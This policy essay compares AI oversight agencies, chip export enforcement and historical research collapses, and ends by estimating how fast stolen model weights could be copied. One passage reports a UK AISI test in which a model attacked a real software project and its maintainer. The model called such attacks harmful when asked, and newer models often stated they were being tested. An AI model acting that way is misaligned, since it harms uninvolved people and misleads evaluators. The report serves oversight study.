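Britain founded its institute in the same month as the United States and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. In 2024, the EU set up its AI Office within the European Commission to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | About €46.5 million at its launch |
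| **Staff** | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, only some of them working on advanced models |
| **Power over developers** | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
| **Published results** | Own reports stopped in 2026 | Regular test reports and research | Mostly guidance and a code of practice |

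The British budget figure comes from the AP's comparison, and the American headcount is an estimate. If each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what a government body can do with funding but no legal power. In July 2026 it was testing an Anthropic model's hacking ability when the model began acting against a real software project and the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. It then investigated its own test and published the findings in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026).

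The investigators reran the scenario with changes to see what had caused the behaviour. When they told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, it attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful, so an examiner who had only interviewed it would have learned little about what it would do. Newer models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

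The incident also reflects badly on the institute. It ran the test with internet access on and the model's safeguards off, and an examiner that handles dangerous systems can cause the kind of accident it is testing for. But its staff had time to repeat the experiment and were free to publish an account that embarrassed both themselves and a leading developer. A team of 33 with orders not to publish would have found it difficult to do either.

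UK AISI still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. If a developer refused to share a model, the institute could complain to ministers but could not order the company to hand it over. The EU AI Office can give such an order, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model withdrawn from the European market. It has less of a record in testing than UK AISI, and has hired outside contractors to help build its evaluations.

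An agency's legal power may matter more than the record so far suggests, because companies have a reason to cooperate with an agency that can fine them, even before it does. But an agency without strong testers has to rely mostly on documents the company wrote.

### Pay and hiring

The main US civil service pay scale ends just under $200,000 a year, and UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Leading developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much in salary and shares. Some people will accept less for a few years because they find the work important or want to see how government operates, but an agency that relies on them has to keep replacing people just as they become useful.

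Legislators can add their own limits. Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. He tried to remove the cap but withdrew that amendment too, again because nobody knew the right number.

Conflicts of interest further shrink the pool of candidates. Many of the people who best understand how developers train and test models have worked for one. An agency can ask them to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. The removal of Burns went further, since it treated the earlier job itself as disqualifying. Such a rule is defensible because an examiner may go easy on old colleagues. But the White House was already at odds with Anthropic, and Axios notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed disdain for the company. Excluding a developer's former staff can protect an agency from that company's influence but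 make the agency more dependent on politicians.

Frequent changes at the top probably do some damage whatever the reason for them, as the studies of Brazilian and Italian towns would suggest.

### What the courts have changed

For forty years American judges followed a rule known as Chevron deference. If a law was ambiguous, they accepted the responsible agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means.

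Suppose Congress required tests of any model that "poses a serious risk to public safety", and the agency decided that this included a small company's modified copy of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Under the old rule, the company would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable. Now it only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better. Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly giving the agency the power to define the term, so the ruling still allows flexible AI laws but makes careful drafting more valuable.

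The same month, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the financial regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. An AI agency that tried to fine developers through its own hearings could face a similar challenge.

The Supreme Court's most recent decision concerns who can dismiss an agency's leaders. Since 1914 the law had let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, saying only that her service did not fit the administration's priorities (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). A lower court ruled the dismissal unlawful, citing the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court overturned that precedent 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026,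 according to the National Constitution Center.

According to the National Law Review, the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. Congress designed the commission for five members from both parties, but the decision leaves it with two, both from the president's party. The court treated the Federal Reserve differently and did not let Trump remove one of its governors, according to the National Constitution Center.

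CAISI's directors were never protected from being dismissed by the president over a disagreement, so the ruling does not change their position. But it closes off an obvious way to improve on CAISI, which was for Congress to create a commission for advanced AI whose members had that protection. To correct a developer, the commission would need much the same powers that led the court to put the FTC under presidential control. A body that only tested models and published the results might be easier to protect, but it would have to leave enforcement to another body.

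Defenders of the ruling see this as democratic accountability. A commission that could halt a company's most expensive project would hold a lot of power, and voters would have no way to remove its members if no elected official could. But a president can also use the power of dismissal to keep voters from learning about a problem, which weakens this argument in the case of AI testing.

### Chip export controls as a test of enforcement

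The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, can refuse licences, fine companies and refer cases to prosecutors. Congress gave the bureau $191 million in 2025, about 19 times CAISI's allocation. The controls are therefore a useful test of how well the government can enforce AI rules when it has the legal powers to do so.

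Enforcement of US export controls on AI chips has had mixed results. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. They also found that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. The wide range is itself evidence of weak enforcement, since a regulator with good information would know more precisely how many chips were smuggled. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with its chips ("3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony", PBS News, December 2026).

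Chinese developers could also legally avoid the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...". The government took four years to close this gap. The new rule will also be harder to enforce than the old ones, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but needs customer records, and some skill at tracing who is behind shell companies, to find out who is renting them.

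Chip controls can have an effect even when companies find ways around them. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all rented access to Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources cited in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026).

Enforcement also depends on whether leaders support the rule, which more inspectors cannot change. On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors announced they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

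### How many people one proposal would need

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, is the most detailed recent proposal for oversight from a developer. It calls for a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is intended to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them.

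Amodei gives no staffing figure. The rough estimate here assumes five developers and a government that does all the testing and inspection itself. Some of the workload figures come from a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which, according to The Decoder, would have each developer issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The remaining figures are guesses.

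| Yearly work for one developer | Assumption | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Review risk reports | 2 reports, 4 people, 8 weeks each | 64 |
| Test new models | 4 models, 10 people, 6 weeks each | 240 |
| Follow up incidents | 12 incidents, 2 people, 2 weeks each | 48 |
| Decide whether training may go ahead | 4 decisions, 3 people, 4 weeks each | 48 |
| **Total** | | **400** |

Let $d$ be the number of developers, $W$ the person-weeks of work each one creates, $h$ the weeks an employee works in a year, $e$ the evaluators stationed inside each company and $s$ the managers, lawyers, security staff and other support as a share of the specialists. The number of staff is then

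$$N = (1+s)\,d\left(\frac{W}{h} + e\right)$$

Six evaluators per company is a reasonable starting point. The non-profit METR has placed six employees at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With 44 working weeks a year and one support employee for every two specialists, the answer is

$$N = 1.5 \times 5 \times \left(\frac{400}{44} + 6\right) \approx 113$$

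The number of staff the government would need depends heavily on who does the work inside the companies. If private evaluators did it and the government assigned one official per developer to supervise them, the government would need about 76 people. If each developer created twice as much work and needed twelve evaluators, the government would need about 226. AI tools could reduce the hours, though probably least for decisions that have to stand up in court.

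| | People | Yearly cost at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's present budget | At most 33 | $10 million |
| Proposal with private evaluators inside companies | 76 | $23 million |
| Proposal with government evaluators | 113 | $34 million |
| Proposal with double the work and evaluators | 226 | $68 million |

CAISI would have to more than double in size for even the cheapest version of oversight, and the $20 million in Obernolte's bill would not quite pay for it. The withdrawn $100 million amendment would have covered the most expensive version, with about $32 million left for computing. UK AISI already has roughly enough technical staff for the middle version, but many of them do research, and none of them can block a training run. The EU AI Office has more than 125 people, but many work on other parts of the AI Act.

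These are small numbers for a government. Finding a hundred people with the right skills is much harder than funding their salaries, and the companies under inspection are recruiting the same people. Private evaluation is also expanding quickly. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average about $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISSI's allocation.

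Using private evaluators would save the government money but give it another set of organisations to check. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators inside a company may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on its decisions. A government official with the power to demand unredacted findings would help with all of these problems.

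In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf was responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, and the November proposal partly meets the objection to self-policing by giving the government the power to block training. But a delay that applies equally to all developers also preserves the leader's lead, so a government would need to decide for itself how long the delay should be.

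Timing may be harder to get right than staffing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait of its own and delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company whose model was wrongly blocked could therefore lose much of its lead, and it would probably sue.

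The six weeks of testing assumed above would fit into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one, and only if the agency started at once. A 43-day funding lapse like the one in 2025 would use up most of a 60-day wait and nearly half of a 90-day one. The law would have to specify what happens if the agency has not finished by the deadline. If training may then go ahead, a government breakdown lets an untested model through, but if the company has to keep waiting, an unrelated dispute in Congress could hold up the whole industry.

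## What happened to research when earlier states collapsed

Funding lapses and late grants happen while the constitution still holds. Economists studying how research fares in a political collapse have mostly used two twentieth-century cases. Germany's constitutional order failed in 1933, but its ministries and universities kept working and carried out the new regime's orders. In 1991, the Soviet Union lost both its constitutional order and its central government's control of taxes and territory.

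### Russian science after 1991

The state budget paid for about 97% of Soviet science at the end of the 1980s, and military work took about three quarters of all the resources, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*. When that budget disappeared, no other large funder could take over. Their figures for Russia show what followed:

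| | 1991 | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending on civilian science, % of national income** | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| **Research staff, % of the 1990 level** | 86.3 | 78.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

The first row understates the fall, because national income was shrinking too. Measured in money, federal spending on civilian science dropped about fivefold.

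Staff numbers fell more slowly than spending, partly because institutes kept employees they could hardly pay. Scientists' average salary ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy. To protect wages, directors almost stopped buying equipment, and some rented out rooms. Many researchers stayed on the staff list while earning their living elsewhere, so the official figures probably overstate how many people were still doing research.

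Most of those who gave up research stayed in Russia. During the heaviest outflow, in 1992 and 1993, about ten people left science for other work inside Russia for each one who went abroad. Estimates of how many researchers emigrated between 1993 and 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000 because nobody surveyed the whole country. Many emigrants also gave up research. About 70% of the mostly eminent scientists who left around 1990 continued in research, compared with 20–40% of those who left in 1992 and 1993.

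The losses later shifted to younger people. The share of researchers in their thirties fell from 24% in 1994 to 18% in 1998, which left fewer people to run laboratories and train students a decade later. Staff numbers stopped falling in 1999, the first year since the Soviet Union dissolved that the government delivered the science budget it had promised.

### What $500 could do

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation began by giving more than 28,000 of them one-off grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time. Ganguli (2017) found in *Saving Soviet Science* that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists who only just qualified.

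The foundation was in a hurry and used a simple rule, which required applicants to have at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. A physicist with one paper from 1988 and two from 1992 qualified, but a colleague with one from 1987 and two from 1992 did not. Ganguli could therefore compare people just either side of the cutoff, much as the Italian and Brazilian studies did with close elections.

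An earlier draft, also called *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), gives the workings. Many eligible scientists never applied, so falling on the right side of the 1988 line raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. It also raised average output in 1994–1997 by about 0.4 papers. If the grants caused that whole jump, the effect on each person who received one because of the rule is

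$$\frac{\text{jump in papers}}{\text{jump in share with a grant}} = \frac{0.4}{0.15} \approx 2.7$$

Ganguli's regression estimate is lower, at 1.9 extra papers, but that is still more than double the output of scientists just below the line, who published 1.7 papers in those years. The grant also raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single payment. A second method, which follows the same scientists over time, found that being eligible raised output by about 20% a year. This is a lower bound on the grant's effect, because the eligible group includes scientists who received nothing.

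The Soros grants had a larger effect outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other donors or well-paid jobs. In Moscow, the grants seem to have reduced emigration. By Ganguli's rough calculation, Soros paid about $100 for each additional paper.

These results apply to scientists near the threshold, and may not hold for the most productive ones, who had better offers from abroad. They also depend on how little other money there was. The same sum would make no difference to a researcher in a well-funded system. $500 was only enough to get someone through a crisis. Soros saw the foundation as a stopgap until other donors stepped in, but Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* reports that those donors had not followed with more permanent grants when he cut it back.

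### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings in Germany

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, a new law forced most Jewish civil servants, including university professors, out of their jobs. About a decade later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the two events to compare how losing scientists and losing buildings affect a department's research.

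The method works because neither loss depended much on how well a department was doing. The regime dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, and bomber crews could rarely pick out a particular building in a city.

| | Effect on a department's output at first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of 10% of its scientists** | Down 0.2 standard deviations | The reduction persisted |
| **Loss of 10% of its buildings** | Down 0.05 standard deviations | The reduction did not persist |

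Losing scientists therefore did about four times as much damage at first, and the gap widened as departments rebuilt.

In earlier research, Waldinger found that doctoral students did worse after losing eminent supervisors, but scientists who lost brilliant colleagues were as productive as before. The lasting damage came from hiring. Departments that had dismissed scientists went on to recruit weaker ones, so a department can keep declining long after the dismissals stop.

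The comparison is imperfect because losing a tenth of a department's staff is not equivalent to losing a tenth of its floor space. A mathematician, for example, can work in a borrowed room. Bombed departments recovered because somebody paid to rebuild them, so Waldinger's results do not show how a laboratory fares if nobody ever replaces what it has lost. Russia's institutes kept their buildings in the 1990s but had no money for equipment.

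### What other countries gained

Moser, Voena and Waldinger's *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013) traces all 535 academic chemists at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, of whom 26 later worked in the United States and another 26 in Britain.

Moser and colleagues measured the émigrés' effect on American invention by comparing patents across 166 technical fields in which German or Austrian chemists had patented. The émigrés had worked in 60 of these fields, and only other German chemists had worked in the remaining 106. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

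Moser and colleagues checked whether the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to grow. They ran a second analysis based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none could have been planning around American prospects. The estimate rose to 71%. This suggests that the émigrés had, if anything, ended up in less promising fields, perhaps because antisemitism kept them out of some jobs. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate shrinks noticeably when the analysis accounts for each field's earlier trend.

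Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to these fields rather than from established inventors becoming more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors, and the co-inventors' collaborators, stayed unusually active in the same fields for decades.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after the collapse and 336 settled in the United States. These 336 were among the best, having published an average of 18 papers each before 1992, compared with 8 for those who stayed behind.

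Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades. Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for each American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. The newcomers therefore competed with some Americans much more than with others. Borjas and Doran estimated the effect with the model

$$y_{it} = \phi_i + \phi_t + X_{it}\beta + \theta\,(T_t \times \text{overlap}_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

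Here $y_{it}$ is the number of papers that American $i$ published in year $t$. The two $\phi$ terms remove fixed differences between people and between years, and $X$ accounts for experience. $T$ is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before, and the overlap is the correlation between an American's mix of fields and the Soviet mix. The estimate of $\theta$ is −0.13. An American whose mix matched the Soviet one perfectly would have published about 0.13 × 17 = 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose mix was uncorrelated with it. The average American published 6.8 papers in that period, so the effect is large, though few people had close to a perfect match.

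Young mathematicians in fields that Soviet mathematicians had favored were especially likely to stop publishing. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré produced about as much highly cited work as before, while others in their fields produced less, though these coauthors may have been stronger to begin with. The émigrés' students later published more than other students.

Borjas and Doran estimate that Americans would have published about 7,550 papers a year without the influx. They actually published about 7,400, and the émigrés added about 430. The net gain for the country as a whole, roughly 280 papers a year, is too small to distinguish from chance.

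The main reason was probably a shortage of jobs. Mathematics departments that awarded doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in the 1990–91 academic year and 6,147 four years later, so almost every post an émigré took was one that an American did not get. Chemistry in the 1930s had more room to grow, because companies could hire inventors and nothing capped the number of patents. The discipline may also matter. Ganguli found that among Russian migrants to the United States, life scientists and chemists contributed more to spreading the migrants' ideas there than physicists and mathematicians did.

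Americans also began to use Soviet research that had been available for years. Publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but Americans seldom cited them. In 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a radiation belt around the Earth, although Soviet rockets had found it in 1959 and the report was already out in English. After the collapse, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and the share going to papers from before the collapse also rose. Americans had needed someone to tell them which of the available work was worth reading. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor suggested a way to approach it.

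### Securing Soviet weapons, materials and experts

Unlike a loss of mathematicians, which mostly harms the country itself, a loss of control over plutonium endangers other countries too. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed that the United States help secure the Soviet arsenal. That November Congress authorised up to $400 million of defence money for this, according to Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The weapons were in four Soviet republics that were about to become independent: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

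The Nunn–Lugar programme paid contractors to supply secure railway wagons and storage containers, cut up bombers and submarines, and install fences, alarms and inventory systems. The successor governments still owned the weapons and decided which sites Americans could visit. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. In a separate operation in 1994, the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee.

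The work took decades. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists 7,616 deactivated warheads, 82% of the target for 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that the US government was still requesting about $880 million a year for such work in the former Soviet states more than twenty years after the collapse. Most of the cooperation with Russia wound down after the underlying agreement expired in June 2013.

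Soviet weapons scientists' knowledge was harder to secure than warheads. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre directly paid those working on approved projects so that their institutes could not take the money. It spent roughly $800 million over its first fifteen years or so and supported tens of thousands of people.

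It is hard to tell how much the western aid achieved. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed Russian scientists in 2002 and 2003 and found that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those with western grants were less willing, and Ganguli cites the survey as a sign that the aid worked. But scientists who sought western grants may have preferred the West anyway. Some of the money also went to people it was not meant for. In 2007 Congress's auditors checked a similar programme at the US Energy Department and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects they reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience.

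Some nuclear material and weapons leaked despite these efforts. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. Nobody noticed because the institute wrote off small losses as normal waste, and the police caught him by chance. In December 1994 Czech police found nearly 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague. Around 2000, smugglers sold Ukrainian cruise missiles, without warheads, to Iran and China. Russian officers did stop a group of missile engineers who were leaving for North Korea from a Moscow airport in 1992.

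These are only the cases that were discovered, so how much leaked is unknown. There is no confirmed theft of an intact nuclear warhead. Nunn–Lugar may have helped prevent this, but special military units guarded the warheads throughout, and there is no similar collapse without foreign help for comparison.

### Three patterns and their exceptions

The German and Soviet cases suggest that people matter more to research than buildings do, that knowledge moves to other countries, and that security fails while the dangerous assets are still there, though none of these patterns holds everywhere.

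Waldinger's study is strong evidence that people matter more to research than buildings, and Russia's experience is consistent with this. The number of Russian research organisations fell much more slowly than the number of researchers, but an open institute did little for science if its staff worked elsewhere. The pattern is probably weaker in fields that depend on experiments. In a 2000 survey that Dezhina and Graham cite, about 30% of researchers gave worsening equipment shortages as a reason to emigrate, while more than half gave low pay. The Soviet Union was strongest in mathematics and theoretical physics, which need little equipment, so its record may make laboratories look less important than they are. Physical protection was essential for weapons materials. A better inventory at Luch would have exposed the engineer's theft regardless of how much the engineer was paid.

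Expertise can move abroad when a state collapses, but in the Soviet case far more was lost than moved. Only about 9% of Soviet mathematicians emigrated, whereas more than half of the German chemists dismissed under the Nazis found work in Britain or the United States alone. This is probably because the Germans had little choice but to leave, while a Russian physicist could stay and go into business. The receiving country also needs enough jobs for the newcomers, as American mathematics shows.

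The claim about security fits Soviet uranium and plutonium well, since they remained in place for years while the borders, wages and police controls that had protected them fell apart. It also fits Germany in 1945, when American and British troops removed about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from a plant at Stassfurt before Soviet forces could reach it. It does not fit Germany in 1933, when the constitution failed but the state kept firm control of its arsenal. A state's hold on dangerous assets seems to loosen when the state itself collapses, not when only the regime breaks down, and even in a collapse the best-guarded assets may stay secure.

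### How advanced AI differs

Only the state paid Soviet scientists, but a private AI company can keep paying its researchers after a government falls, as long as its customers and banks survive. A collapse of public budgets alone would therefore not push those researchers out of the field. Academic researchers and government testers depend more on state funding, as Soviet scientists did, and emergency grants like Soros's would probably help them most.

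AI models are also much easier to use without their makers than Soviet research was. American mathematicians had access to translated Soviet papers for decades, but made much more use of them after the authors arrived. Someone who has never met a model's developers can run it from a copy of its weights. Nunn–Lugar worked by counting, guarding and destroying scarce objects, and a stolen kilogram of uranium leaves a gap in an accurate inventory. Copying a model leaves no such gap, because the original stays in place, and destroying the original does not remove the copy. Building the next model still takes experienced people, so the German and Soviet evidence about losing scientists remains relevant to that work.

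## What political collapse would do to AI development

Developers need chips, electricity, researchers, money, enforceable contracts and protection from theft, and no country has all of these at home. Current figures and past events show what each input depends on. But no state with a leading AI industry has ever collapsed, so the timescales in this table and the four scenarios further on are inferences.

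| Input | State functions it relies on | Time to fail | Time to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip production** | Steady power and water, customs, defence | Days to weeks | Five years or more |
| **Data centres and electricity** | Grid regulation, permits, policing | Days if power fails, otherwise years | One to three years, by building elsewhere |
| **Researchers** | Physical safety, visas, stable money | Months | Weeks to months |
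| **Capital** | Securities law, a central bank, predictable policy | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| **Contracts and property** | Courts, registries, bailiffs | At once for new long contracts, months for old ones | Months, by signing under another country's law |
| **Security of models** | Police, counter-intelligence, prosecutors | Weeks to months | Hours, for a stolen copy |

### Chips

*Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. TSMC, a company in Taiwan that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan's share of all advanced logic chips, including phone and PC processors, is lower, at 62%, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

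TSMC also does almost all advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory closely enough to exchange data at high speed, according to a New York Times report summarised in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026).

The company's American factories show how slowly this work moves. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first factory there is still increasing its production, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The consultant Handel Jones estimates that it makes about 30,000 wafers a month, while Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced ones, according to another New York Times report summarised in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*. He also estimates that Arizona provides 10–12% of TSMC's supply and is about two generations behind Taiwan's best process. TSMC still sends the Arizona chips back to Taiwan for packaging,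 and Taiwanese rules require its foreign factories to stay at least one generation behind.

Chips already in a data centre are much less vulnerable than the factories that make them. The chips run for years with electricity, cooling and occasional repairs. If TSMC stopped production, AI companies would keep the compute they had but could add very little to it.

China makes some of its own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of all the compute in China.

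### Data centres and electricity

The United States hosts 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. A few very large sites matter most for training advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Atlanta have each held the record.

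According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, about as much as New York State. Private utilities and regional operators run most of the American grid, so it would probably survive a change of regime, but it would be less likely to survive fighting. Data centers' backup generators typically have fuel for only a day or two. A grid can also fail while the government stays in office. In March 2019, after years of neglect, most of Venezuela lost power for several days.

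A company can ship its servers abroad, but it then needs a building there with enough power. Large data center projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects for Europe by 2031. The same forecast projects that China will have about 15% of the world's compute by then, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves the United States with about 69%.

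### Researchers

China has the world's largest concentration of AI talent, according to McBride. But the think tank MacroPolo found that, among the top fifth of researchers with papers at a leading conference in 2022, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, although 47% had earned their first degree in China. These figures are old for this field, but they suggest that many of the people who build American AI have already moved countries once.

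Skilled people can leave quickly when they have somewhere to go. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's total, left in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Far fewer Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, when universities abroad had few posts. AI researchers would find work abroad more easily, and some could keep their employer and move to its office in London or Zurich. Visas might be the main limit, since a host government that feared espionage could refuse them to the researchers who knew most.

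### Capital and the sell-off of November 2026

The largest builders of AI data centres increasingly need outside money. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so they would depend on how safe investors think the future is.

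The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave some evidence of how investors respond to politics. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5%. The hundred biggest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026). Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9% and those in its rival AMD fell 17%. Investors feared that Democrats, who had won both chambers of Congress and many governorships, would slow the construction of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

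Smaller companies that rent out AI computing also fell sharply. CoreWeave lost 10%, and the yearly price of insuring its debt against default reached a record 12.7% of the sum insured. Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40% after a default, so the price corresponds to a default risk of about

$$\frac{0.127}{1-0.4} \approx 0.21$$

or 21% a year. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing it.

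Smith treats the sell-off as a response to the election, and the order of events partly supports this. Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that the wider market rose the day after the vote. But Vistra, a power company, fell 14% that day and Vertiv, which equips data centres, fell 13%, while some big technology companies rose. A general panic would not have hit the suppliers of data-centre builders first.

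The $2.5 trillion fall had other causes too, and nobody can say how much of it was due to the election. The Nasdaq was already about 7% below its October record, and higher interest rates had worried lenders to AI companies since late summer. On the day of the fall, Qualcomm and Arm dropped after weak earnings in the technology sector, Asian markets had fallen overnight, and oil prices rebounded.

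Some analysts wondered whether the fall would delay Anthropic's IPO. It went ahead two weeks later and raised about $81 billion, the most of any IPO, the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). An orderly election can therefore raise the cost of capital for weak borrowers within two days without preventing strong ones from raising money. A regime breakdown would be a much larger shock, and investors would have less reason to expect it to pass.

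### Contracts and property law

AI companies depend on long-term contracts. Anthropic's spending commitments, for example, have value to its suppliers only if a court would enforce them. Lenders who finance a data centre likewise count on being able to seize it if the borrower stops paying.

If the courts lost their independence, most companies would probably keep to existing contracts for a while because they would still want each other's business. But new twenty-year agreements would immediately become hard to get. Foreign owners would have particular reason to worry. In March 2022 Russia let its airlines keep hundreds of aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies, and a government could treat leased AI chips the same way.

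Trade-secret law also discourages departing employees from taking code with them, but this deterrent weakens if no court is likely to hear the case.

### Physical and digital security

A model's weights take up little space. Two trillion parameters at one byte each come to two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief would need

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^9} = 16{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

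or about four and a half hours. Developers can slow this down by limiting how much data may leave their servers, and Anthropic has done so since 2025.

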